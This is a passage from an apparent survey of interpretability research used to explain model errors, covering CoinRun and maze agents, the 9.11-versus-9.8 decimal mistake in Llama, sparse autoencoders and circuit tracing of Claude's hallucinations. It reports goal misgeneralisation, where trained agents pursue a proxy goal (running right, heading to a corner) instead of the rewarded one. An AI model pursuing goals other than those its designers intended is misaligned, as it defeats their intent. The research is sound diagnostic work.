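| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is clear, but the individual ratings vary a lot. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other only 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings were subjective. The raters were not told how many levels a network had trained on, but they could sometimes guess, because a network that has memorised its levels produces an unusually smooth value curve. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which could have biased the result. Hilton and colleagues call the results mainly illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

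The criteria also marked features down for giving importance to background objects, which ought not to matter. But a network that has memorised its levels relies on those objects. Someone could understand that a feature responds to a particular cloud shortly before the end of level 37 and still have to mark it down. Part of the link between interpretability and success on new levels therefore comes from how the researchers defined interpretability.

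If the hypothesis is right, the worse a network copes with new situations, the less clear the pictures would be, which would limit their use for diagnosis. The hypothesis is also a reason for caution about studies that use very few levels. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares heat maps from five kinds of agent, each trained on only ten CoinRun levels. Going by Hilton's results, such agents have probably memorised a good deal of scenery, so their maps may not be a good guide to agents trained on thousands of levels.

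### The moved coin

In all of Hilton's training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained similar agents on 100,000 levels with the coin in that position, then moved it to random places that the character could reach. The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. They also tested the network that Hilton and colleagues had published, and it behaved the same way.

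An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it by accident, so counting coins can hide the fault. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A simple program that moved right and sometimes jumped collected it in 55.50%, without using any information from the screen. The difference might be entirely due to the trained agent being better at staying alive.

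To find out what the agent had learned instead, Langosco and colleagues compared the value function's output on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin visible. The output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no significant difference at any stage. In maps of which pixels affected the output, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the researchers could not tell from the maps whether the coin mattered too.

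The agent's value function favoured the end wall, but its policy simply moved right. This showed in a test that let the character pass through the wall. The value function peaked just before the wall, yet the agent kept going right and passed through it all 114 times it got there. A correct account of the value function would therefore have led to a wrong prediction about the policy.

The role of training is also unusually clear in this case, because researchers changed the training levels and trained agents again. When only 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, agents missed the moved coin much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. These results are good evidence that the coin's fixed position caused the fault, but they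 do not explain why agents learned "go right" when "go to the coin" earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn whichever goal is easier, and moving right requires no coin detector.

### What the pictures could have warned of

Hilton's interface had a clear group for coins, and coins raised the value function. A reader who took this at face value might reasonably have concluded that the agent was trying to get the coin.

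There were some clues to the contrary, though they are much easier to see in hindsight. In the display of where the coin group responds, the left half of the screen was blank. The character is always in the middle of the screen, so this meant that the network had never seen a coin behind it. The background shape that activated the coin detectors was next to a wall, which is where coins always were. And in discussing why some attributions had an unexpected sign, Hilton and colleagues remarked that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose that the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could then learn any of these combinations (the first two are Hilton's examples):

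| Effect of coin | Effect of wall | Both visible | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| +3 | −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

In training, the coin and the wall always appear at about the same time, so all three work equally well. They differ only when someone separates the coin from the wall, as Langosco and colleagues did. Hilton and colleagues used the example to explain a puzzling attribution and did not ask what the agent would do with a coin in the middle of a level.

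The visualisations could have given researchers the idea for the right experiment, but not a way to predict its result. Most of the published analysis concerned the value function, which does not choose the agent's moves, so attributions to the action logits would have been more relevant. These could be used to compare "right" with "left" in a frame where the coin is to the left, but the game as designed never produces such a frame. The idea for these experiments actually came from a general worry that trained systems might pursue the wrong goal. Hubinger had proposed a version with a maze, which could be run without examining any neurons.

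The researchers later applied Hilton's tools to levels with moved coins. The coin now generally received no positive attribution. When they grouped the channels again using the new frames, several groups contained coins, some mixed with buzzsaws and others with coloured ground. No group seemed to detect coins independently of their location. This fits the diversity hypothesis quite well, because training had never varied the coin's surroundings.

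They considered these results inconclusive, and the comparison had at least two flaws. First, Hilton's network had trained on the original CoinRun, but the moved-coin levels came from a slightly different version in Procgen, a later collection of games. That version lacks the grey squares that show the character's speed, so more than the coin's position had changed. Second, the new groups came from the new frames, so if coins mattered less there, the method might not have picked out a coin group even though the original coin channel still worked. A better comparison would keep the old groups, use the same version of the game throughout and move only the coin. It would also measure separately whether the coin channel is less active and whether its activation has less effect on the output, since either could reduce the attribution.

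### Cheese in a maze

Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a maze game where the agent is a mouse looking for cheese. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. This tendency weakened only gradually as they trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in larger areas around the corner. In another version, the mouse learned to find a yellow line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. In a third game, keys opened chests and only the chests earned a reward. An agent trained with few keys collected far more than it could use when keys were plentiful.

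*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the network controlling one of these mice, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares nearest the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. The researchers could predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy without any information about neurons. They used only three distances in the maze, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the two routes parted.

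They then plotted the activations of 128 channels about halfway through the network for the same maze with the cheese in different places. In eleven channels, the active spot followed the cheese. This is about the simplest kind of neuron visualisation, but it has an advantage over a collection of inputs that strongly activate a neuron, because only the cheese's position changes between pictures.

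Mini and colleagues tested the eleven channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, replacing their activations with those from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, such replacements changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision point in 11% of cases, compared with 40% when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else. So the channels mostly carry the cheese's position, along with a little other information.

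Setting a single activation in one channel to a high value, out of 32,768 in that layer, was often enough to send the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. The average probability of each correct step towards the chosen square was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting cheese on the square worked better still, so the researchers had not found all the ways the network locates cheese, much as with Hilton's buzzsaws.

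This is one of the best demonstrations that a picture of a neuron can lead to control over behaviour, but the eleven channels explain how the mouse finds the cheese, not the fault, which is that it sometimes goes to the corner. To study the fault, Mini and colleagues recorded how all the activations changed when they extended the maze further towards the top right. Adding this difference to the activations made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make it less likely. They calculated a similar difference for the cheese, and subtracting it made the mouse ignore the cheese, while adding it had no effect. They could therefore make the fault worse in two ways, but neither of the changes that might have repaired it worked.

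Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied the same maze network using other visualisations. In its first layer they found channels that responded to walls, paths and corners, but none specific to the cheese. They wondered whether the network had learned to ignore cheese because its position in training was so predictable. The eleven channels deeper in the network are evidence against that, and suggest that examining only the early layers can give the wrong idea of what a network has learned. Trim and Grayston also made heat maps of which parts of the maze affected the mouse's choice. In one maze the area around the cheese stood out strongly, but the mouse moved away from it. Such a map can show that the cheese affects a decision without showing whether it makes the mouse move closer or further away.

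### Larger and newer agents

Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, studied a much larger agent, with 250 million weights, that had learned to play the building game Minecraft partly from videos of people playing it. The agent normally starts by chopping down a tree. When the researchers placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves, the agent attacked him as if he were a tree trunk, and in about 30% of attempts it punched him to death. The researchers had to hold the villager in place with invisible blocks, because otherwise he ran away and the agent stopped attacking.

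The explanation is convincing, since brown below green is a good clue to a tree in that game. Jucys and colleagues had produced many pictures of the network's internal workings, but none of these led to the discovery. The researchers thought of the test because they knew that image classifiers often rely on incidental features.

Some agents receive a list of measurements instead of a picture, which makes their neurons easier to describe. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses logical formulas like those of Mu and Andreas to describe the neurons of an agent that lands a spacecraft on a pad. The formula for neuron 5 depended mainly on the craft being to the right of the pad. When the researchers moved the craft to the left, the neuron's output fell from 4.00 to −4.48 and the agent switched from the left engine to the main one.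 They take this as proof that the formula captures the agent's real reasoning. However, moving the craft affects every neuron that depends on its position, so neuron 5 might have changed without causing the switch. Resetting only that neuron would be a fairer test.

More recent work often uses sparse autoencoders. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains one on an agent that sorts shapes into buckets, and also requires the learned features to predict the agent's action logits. This should help avoid the problem in CoinRun, where the most closely studied output was not the one that chose the moves. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) uses 2,048 learned features to look for patterns that go with success or failure in 500 attempts by robot-controlling networks. A feature active in failed attempts might reveal why a robot fails, or it might just respond to the sight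 of something the robot has already dropped. One way to tell would be to check whether the feature becomes active before the first mistake, then suppress it and see whether the robot succeeds more often.

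## Why a language model said that 9.11 is larger than 9.8

When asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often answers 9.11. Researchers at Transluce studied this mistake by reading descriptions of the model's neurons and then switching some of them off. Other researchers have traced this error, or similar ones, to how models store digits and to the wording of the prompt. The neuron explanation has the best experimental support, but it is less specific than it first appears.

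### Bible verses

In October 2024 Transluce released Monitor, an interface for examining Llama that uses the neuron descriptions by Choi and colleagues. When the user asks the model a question, Monitor lists the neurons that were active or had a high attribution to the answer. It groups neurons with related descriptions and flags groups that seem unrelated to the question. The user can then weaken a group by describing it in words.

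Meng, Huang and colleagues (2024) used the 9.8 question as a case study in *Monitor*. The neurons that stood out had descriptions about the attacks of 11 September, gravity and Bible verses. The numbers probably activate these neurons because Americans write the date of the attacks as 9/11, gravity accelerates a falling object by 9.8 metres per second every second, and many books of the Bible have a verse 9:8 and a verse 9:11.

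The dates and verses also suggest how the mistake might arise, because 11 September is later than 8 September and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. A model that was partly treating the numbers as dates or verses would put 9.11 after 9.8 and might call it larger. The association between 9.8 and gravity may explain why the gravity neurons were active, but not why the model said 9.11 was larger.

The researchers then tested the model on 1,280 comparison questions. The unaltered model got 55% right, and guessing would have got about 50%. When they switched off 500 neurons whose descriptions matched "Bible verses", about 0.1% of the model's neurons, accuracy rose to 76%. Switching off random sets of neurons left accuracy between 54% and 57%.

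That is about 270 more correct answers out of 1,280, and it cuts the share of wrong answers from 45% to 24%. With this many questions, luck would normally change the accuracy by only a point or two. Combining three concepts gave 79% according to the study's table and 77% according to its text. Either way, the other two concepts added little, perhaps because the "Bible verses" set already contained most of the neurons that mattered.

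Neurons described as being about climbing also fired, but they turned out not to contribute to the mistake. Climbing would have been a plausible explanation, because American rock climbers grade routes 5.9, 5.10 and 5.11 in order of difficulty, which puts 5.11 above 5.9. Someone who had only read the neurons' descriptions would have had no reason to favour the Bible-verse explanation over the climbing one.

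### What the 500 neurons might be doing

Meng and colleagues offer other explanations for the improvement. One is that the Bible neurons were a general distraction, so removing some of their activity helped because it was irrelevant and interfered with the comparison, not because the model confuses decimals with verses. The random sets are a weak control for this, because they may contain few neurons that are strongly active on these questions. The climbing neurons are a better control, since they were active and did not matter. A proper control would use several sets of 500 neurons that were as active as the Bible neurons and had equally high attributions, but whose descriptions were unrelated to numbered lists.

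Alternatively, the neurons may be polysemantic, since Choi and colleagues had seen "bible" neurons active on unrelated text. Some of the 500 might respond to any two numbers separated by a punctuation mark, including verses, dates, times, version numbers and decimals. The intervention would still work, but "the model thinks of Bible verses" would be the wrong explanation.

Testing the model on numbers that cannot be Bible verses should distinguish between these readings. Psalms has the most chapters of any book in the Bible, at 150, so 412.8 and 412.11 cannot be verses. If the neurons are specific to verses, they should be less active for these numbers, and switching them off should help less. If they respond to the punctuation, the change of number should make little difference.

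Meng and colleagues also warn that they may have overfitted their intervention, because they tested it on the same questions they developed it on. Testing it on new questions would settle that. Reporting results separately for two kinds of pair would also help. For pairs like 9.8 and 9.11, verse order gives the wrong answer, but for pairs like 9.2 and 9.31 it gives the right one. If the neurons make the model use verse order, switching them off should improve its answers on the first kind and leave those on the second unchanged or slightly worse. If the neurons only distract the model, its answers on both kinds should improve unless they are already all correct.

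A reader who commented on *Introducing Transluce*, the organisation's founding letter, reported a similar repair. Llama had said that "berry" contained no r's. Monitor showed groups of neurons about currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees, and when the reader suppressed them, the model correctly counted two. The example covers only one question, and either a specific confusion or a general distraction could explain it. But it suggests that the method can find associations few people would have thought of.

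### Digits and tokens

A more common explanation of the 9.11 error is the way the model receives numbers. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, explains that a model often receives "9.11" as three tokens, "9", "." and "11", and "9.9" as "9", "." and "9". If the model compares the last tokens as whole numbers, it judges 9.11 to be larger because 11 is larger than 9. Ni attributes this to tokenisers that split numbers according to how often the pieces occur together in text.

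That cannot be the whole explanation for Llama, because its tokeniser has a token for every whole number from 0 to 999 rather than splitting numbers by frequency. Ni describes this fixed scheme as better for comparing sizes, but it still uses the same token for the 11 in 9.11 as for the 11 in "11 apples".

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, studied how language models represent numbers internally. They started from an odd pattern in addition mistakes. A model that gets the sum of 132, 238, 324 and 139 wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834, even though the last two are closer to the correct answer, 833. When Llama 3 8B added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last.

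The results were similar when the model compared two numbers that differed in one digit. It chose wrongly for 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds. If the model stored each number as a quantity, 121 and 122 should be much harder to tell apart than 121 and 221, but it was wrong most often on the pairs that were furthest apart.

To find the digits, Levy and Geva used probes, simple formulas fitted to read a chosen piece of information from a model's activations. They placed the ten digits around a circle, like the hours on a clock:

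circle(t) = (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

Here t is a digit from 0 to 9. For each digit position, they fitted a probe that mapped the activations to a point near that digit's place on the circle. They used 1,800 numbers for fitting and 200 for testing. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time. A similar probe for the whole number, using one circle with 2,000 places, was right less than 1% of the time.

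Levy and Geva also tested whether the model uses these digits. In a prompt such as "375 + 0 =", they moved the representation of one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should raise or lower the digit by 5. Flipping the 7 should make the model answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in only 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, but it came close in about half. An earlier method of editing numbers produced the intended answer less than 1% of the time. So the digits affect the answer, although the researchers acknowledge that the model probably stores numbers in other ways too.

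They studied only whole numbers and left fractions for later work. Another researcher, Gustavo Sandoval, made the link to 9.11, but storing numbers by digit is neither necessary nor sufficient for the error. A model that compared 9.8 with 9.11 digit by digit from the left would get the right answer, because the nines are equal and 8 is more than 1. To get the wrong answer, it would have to treat the 11 as eleven instead of as one tenth and one hundredth. A model that stored plain quantities would make the same mistake if it treated the 11 as eleven.

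Another possibility is that the model works out the right answer but fails to give it. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) reports a gap of this kind in models asked to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly 55% of the time, but a probe fitted to its activations identified the larger number 95% of the time. Training the model on such questions raised the accuracy of its answers to 96%.

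These results may not carry over to 9.8 and 9.11. Yuchi and colleagues report that the models were 100% accurate when both numbers were in the same notation, so the test pairs evidently did not include any that cause the 9.11 error. They also point out that a probe shows what information is present, not whether the model uses it. Their method could still help locate the error. If a probe fitted to other decimals correctly identified 9.8 as larger while the model answered 9.11, the error would probably arise after the model compared the numbers but before it gave its answer.

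### The wording of the prompt

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) offers a third explanation, that the error depends on how the prompt is laid out. According to the paper, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct always compares 9.8 and 9.11 incorrectly when "Q:" comes before the question and "A:" after it, but always correctly when the question is followed only by "Answer:". The official chat layout also produces the error nearly every time.

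Sandoval reports correcting the error by changing the output of the model's attention heads. Llama has 32 layers with 32 heads in each. Sandoval ran the prompt that works, saved the output of the heads in layer 10, and substituted it for their output in the prompt that fails. The model then answered correctly in all 1,000 trials. The reverse substitution produced the error in all 1,000 trials. The same operation did not work in layers 9 and 11. Substituting whole layers also failed, because the model then produced gibberish.

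The most striking claim is that any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads in layer 10 were enough for a perfect repair, while any seven failed completely and no combination of odd-numbered heads worked. If true, this would be a very exact diagnosis, but it comes from an unreplicated, single-author preprint with serious problems.

The first is how far the repair generalises. The text claims that it succeeded whenever the error occurred, and gives the figure as 80% of the pairs tested. These are the paper's own results for all five pairs, with the answer that a model would give if it compared the digits after the point as whole numbers:

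| Pair | Answer if compared as whole numbers | Model's answer with "Q:" and "A:" | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Wrong | Wrong | 100% |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Wrong | Right | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Wrong | Right | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Wrong | Right | Not needed |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Wrong | Wrong | 0% |

The model made the error in two of the five pairs, and the repair worked in one of them. The other three pairs had no error to repair, and the only obvious way to reach an 80% success rate is to count them as successes. Sandoval suggests that the repair failed for 10.9 and 10.11 because the tokeniser treats two-digit numbers differently, but "10" is a single token for Llama, just like "9". A better explanation is that the model's answer to the working prompt was unclear for this pair, so there was no clearly right answer to transplant.

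If the middle rows are correct, they also count against the simple token explanation, because a model that compared the last tokens as whole numbers should have got all five pairs wrong. The two it got wrong both contain ".11", so the cause might be something particular to that number, such as its association with dates, but five pairs are far too few to tell.

Sandoval used a temperature of zero, so the model always picks its most probable next token, and fixed everything else that could vary. Running the same prompt again should therefore give the same answer, so 1,000 trials provide little more evidence than one. The paper nevertheless reports a confidence interval of 99.7% to 100%. It also gives the chat layout's error rate as 95% in one place and 100% in others, although a single prompt under these conditions should be wrong either always or never. In a comparison of other models, it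 reports error rates such as 95% and 25% from ten runs each, but ten runs can only produce multiples of 10%.

The account of the prompts and heads is inconsistent too. One appendix says the "Q:" and "A:" prompt always works, but the main text says it always fails. The introduction says the repair needs all 32 heads and no smaller group succeeds even partially. A figure caption says each even-numbered head succeeds by itself, but the text says seven of them together fail.

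The paper also claims to have tested every group of even heads and every group of odd heads 50 times. Sixteen heads can form 65,535 groups, so testing both sets would take about 6.5 million runs. The stated computing time for the whole study is four to five hours, which would require more than 360 runs per second, one prompt at a time.

The explanation for the threshold does not work either. Sandoval used a sparse autoencoder to find learned features in layer 10, and says the comparison needs five of them. Each even head supposedly contributes to two or three, so any eight even heads are guaranteed to cover all five features, but seven are not. Suppose one contributing head is enough to cover a feature. If every group of eight covers it, at most seven heads don't contribute to it, so at most one group of seven can miss it. With five features, at most five groups of seven could fail. There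 are 11,440 such groups, and according to the paper, all of them failed.

It would be strange in any case for a head's function to depend on whether its number is even, because the numbers are only labels and Llama's design treats even and odd heads the same. If half of the 32 heads in a layer compared numbers and their positions were random, the chance that they would be exactly the even ones or exactly the odd ones would be about one in 300 million.

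Sandoval also uses the logit lens, a method that converts the activations in each layer into a prediction of the next token, to find the layer where the model's answer is settled. At layer 25, "9" becomes the top prediction for the prompt that works but not for the one that fails. Sandoval treats this "9" as the beginning of the right answer, 9.8, although it could equally be the beginning of 9.11.

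None of this proves that the transplant in layer 10 doesn't work. The basic claims are easy to check, because a test requires only the published model, three short prompts and one intervention. The paper links to its code, but some of its other links for reproducing the results still contain the placeholder "YOUR-USERNAME". Nobody seems to have published a replication. Until someone does, it is reasonable to suspect that the layout of the prompt matters, and to give no weight to the claims about even heads or the threshold of eight.

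*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) looked for a similar fault in larger models that get plus and minus signs wrong in mathematics. Switching off any single attention head had little effect. Switching off all the attention in layer 77 of a Qwen model, where the researchers had expected it to matter most, corrected none of the 44 errors used to develop the method and none of 147 new ones. The study was not a replication, and a different mistake could have a different cause, but these results make a perfect repair from a quarter of one layer's heads look unusual.

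### Do the explanations conflict?

These explanations mostly describe different stages of the model's processing. The tokeniser turns "11" into a single token, and the early layers store it in a form from which its digits can be read. Attention heads then combine it with the rest of the prompt, and neurons in many layers respond to the result. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* shows how the heads and neurons can depend on each other. Switching off some late heads in a Gemma model changed the balance between the right and wrong answers, even though those heads had no direct effect on the output, because they acted through later neurons. If Sandoval's transplant works, it might work by making the Bible neurons less active.

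Independent evidence also suggests that models interpret numbers in more than one way. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) tested how six models rated the similarity of pairs of numbers. The ratings reflected both the numbers' sizes and their similarity as strings of characters, and the string similarity could lead to wrong answers in a realistic decision. Similarly, "9.11" could activate several interpretations at once (a decimal, a date, a verse), and the layout of the prompt could affect which one prevails. This would fit the Monitor results and Sandoval's observation about prompts, but nobody has shown that it happens.

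Sandoval and Meng's group disagree about whether editing neurons can help. Sandoval identified eight neurons that were more active in the failing layout and tried to shift their activations towards those in the working one. This never corrected the answer, and Sandoval concluded that the model also needs the neurons behind the error for correct comparisons, so removing the error would break those too. When Meng's group switched off 500 neurons, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points.

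The two results are easier to reconcile than the conclusions drawn from them. Sandoval's eight neurons had almost the same activations in both layouts, so the intervention barely changed those activations. A neuron that responds to 9.11 as a verse or a date may well do so in either layout, so a search for differences between layouts would miss it. The failure to repair the error with eight neurons chosen this way is therefore weak evidence that no set of neurons can repair it.

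An experiment to separate the explanations could combine both interventions in the same model:

1. Collect several hundred new pairs of decimals, including pairs such as 412.8 and 412.11 that cannot be verses and pairs such as 9.2 and 9.31 for which verse order gives the right answer. Put each pair into all three layouts.
2. Use half of the pairs to choose the neurons and the attention heads, and keep the other half for testing.
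3. Transplant the layer 10 attention from a layout that works to one that fails, and record what happens to the Bible neurons in that layer and later ones. (Neurons in earlier layers have already done their work by then.)
4. Repeat the transplant while holding those neurons at the activations they had when the model gave the wrong answer.

The last step is the most informative. If the error comes back, the layout affects the answer at least partly through the Bible neurons, and the two explanations can be combined. If the model still answers correctly, either the neurons and the layout are separate influences or the neurons matter only as a general distraction. A control set of equally active neurons would help to distinguish these two possibilities. The transplant would also need to match tokens more carefully than Sandoval did. The two prompts have different lengths, and Sandoval matched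 tokens by their position from the start, so the attention output for one word could end up at another.

The token explanation is easy to test at the same time. If the model just compares the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers, it should do as badly on 412.8 and 412.11 as on 9.8 and 9.11, regardless of the Bible neurons' activity.

### Models in 2026

Newer models seem to have stopped making this mistake, though the evidence is thin. In *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, a poll by the software company Opper, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all correctly answered no. The same four were also right in Opper's *is 9.9 bigger than 9.12?*, a question their developers are less likely to have specifically trained them on. But each poll records only one answer per model. The model that Transluce tested on 1,280 questions was right about half the time, and such a model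 could easily get a single question right.

Ni still lists the error among those that the best models frequently make. In the survey's own tests, which covered comparing decimals more generally, Claude Opus 4.6 stayed above 90% accuracy for much longer numbers than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. Ni attributes such differences to the tokenisers, which is possible, but the models also differ in their training and in many other ways.

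Some models have made the opposite mistake, treating software version numbers as decimals. Versions follow the same order as verses, so version 9.11 is later than version 9.9. When 16x Eval, a company that compares models, asked which version was bigger, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 9.9 and justified it with decimal arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose 9.11, but its explanation also confused the version number with a decimal.

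The 500 neurons that Transluce's repair switches off may also help Llama correctly place verse 9:11 after verse 9:8. Anyone who wants to switch them off permanently should first test whether the edited model can still put verses, dates and software versions in order.

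## Neurons or learned features as the thing to inspect

Transluce raised Llama's accuracy on decimals by switching off 500 "Bible verses" neurons, but did not establish that the neurons were about verses. Doubts about what neurons represent have led many researchers to inspect learned features instead. These are directions in the space of activations that a second network picks out. Researchers have used them to explain in unusual detail why a language model makes things up. But learned features also have faults, and in 2026 a group that included two researchers who had worked on Transluce's neuron descriptions argued for returning to neurons.

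### Three features in two neurons

A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across several neurons. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but must represent verses, dates and prices. A verse sets the neurons to (1, 0), a date to (0, 1) and a price to (0.7, 0.7). A later neuron can detect a feature by multiplying the two activations by that feature's pattern and adding the results. For the price detector, a price gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.98, while a verse or a date gives 0.7. If each detector then subtracts 0.7 and outputs zero when the result is negative, the layer works like this:

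| In the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Verse detector | Date detector | Price detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Date | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Price | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Verse and date | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Two neurons can represent three features as long as only one feature appears at a time. When a verse and a date appear together, the price detector responds more strongly than it does to a real price. If that combination is rare in the training text, the arrangement causes few errors in training. But the error would recur whenever the combination did, so superposition can itself cause a systematic mistake.

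The excerpts that activate neuron 1 most all contain verses, so someone examining it would call it a verse neuron. But switching it off also changes the pattern for a price from (0.7, 0.7) to (0, 0.7), which is too weak for the price detector. A repair aimed at verses would therefore stop the network from recognising prices. A list of single neurons would also contain no price neuron, even though the network detects prices.

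### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such patterns from the activations alone. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list f, with one number for each learned feature, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = max(0, W₁(x − b₁) + b₂)

x̂ = W₂f + b₁

Each column of W₂ holds the pattern of one feature. Training adjusts the weights and constants over a large amount of text to minimise

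loss = |x − x̂|² + λ · S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) measures how much of the feature list is in use, either by adding up its entries or by counting those above zero. λ sets the weight of this second term. Researchers then label each feature using the excerpts that activate it most, much as they label neurons.

In the example, the autoencoder could rebuild (0.7, 0.7) exactly from 0.7 of a verse and 0.7 of a date, or from a single price. The price is the right answer, and it gives a lower loss because it uses one feature instead of two. But a single price, at 1.43 times the usual level, also gives a lower loss for the pattern (1, 1), which came from a verse and a date. The penalty relies on the assumption that the description with the fewest features is the true one, and a low loss does not show that the assumption holds.

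### From features to an answer

Knowing which features are active does not show which of them led to the answer. Researchers use circuit tracing to estimate how the features affect one another and the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. Instead of rewriting activations at one point, it learns to reproduce the work of the model's neurons, so its 30 million features can take the neurons' place. For each prompt, the researchers took these steps:

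1. They ran the prompt through the original model and the replacement, and added an error term wherever the two differed. Nobody can interpret the error terms, but they show how much the features leave unexplained.
2. They copied the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, from the original model and held them fixed.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the logit of the answer. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph.
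4. They removed the features and links that contributed little, and grouped features with related meanings by hand.
5. They suppressed or activated some of these groups in the original model and checked whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

One of their simplest prompts requires the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model's output changed to "Sacramento".

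### Why Claude named the wrong paper

Language models sometimes hallucinate, stating made-up information as fact. Lindsey and colleagues first studied how Claude avoids this. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and replied that it could find no record of him. Without the chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Guessing a sport fits early training, which rewards plausible continuations. Later training teaches the model to decline to guess when it answers as an assistant.

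The graph for the apology contains two competing paths. Features related to sport promote the name of a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology and outweighs them. Features that are active on any prompt in the chat format activate this group, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names also increase the group's activation.

When a question is about a well-known person, such as Michael Jordan, the features for that person activate other features for known names and known answers. These features suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball".

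The mistake appeared when the researchers asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy. Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", Krizhevsky's paper on the record-setting network of 2012. Karpathy is known for work on deep learning but did not co-write that paper. When the researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Claude replied that it did not know.

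For Batson, none of the known-answer features were active. For Karpathy, several of them were, though more weakly than for Jordan. The proposed explanation is that Claude recognised Karpathy's name, which suppressed the "can't answer" features even though it could not recall any of his papers. Once it had begun to answer, a famous paper from the right field was a reasonable guess. These are the main interventions:

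| Question | Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate known-name and known-answer features | Names a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress known-answer features | Sometimes gives a word such as "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate unfamiliar-name features | Still does not decline |
| Batson's paper | Activate known-answer features | Makes up an answer |
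| Karpathy's paper | Strongly suppress known-name and known-answer features | Declines to answer |

Suppressing the known-name features changed the outcome on the question the model got wrong, which is good evidence that they contributed to the error. However, the third row shows a failed prediction. The researchers also had to push the features far beyond their normal activations to get interesting effects, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

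Suppressing the features is also a poor repair. It replaced a false answer about Karpathy with a refusal and made the model less confident about Jordan's sport. A useful repair would have to make the known-answer features depend on whether the model can recall the particular fact.

The account predicts that Claude should invent papers most often for researchers whose names it readily recognises but whose papers it cannot recall. One could test this by measuring the known-name features for several hundred researchers and predicting which ones will get a false paper before reading the answers. Lindsey and colleagues report no such test, so the account of this whole class of mistakes rests on one example.

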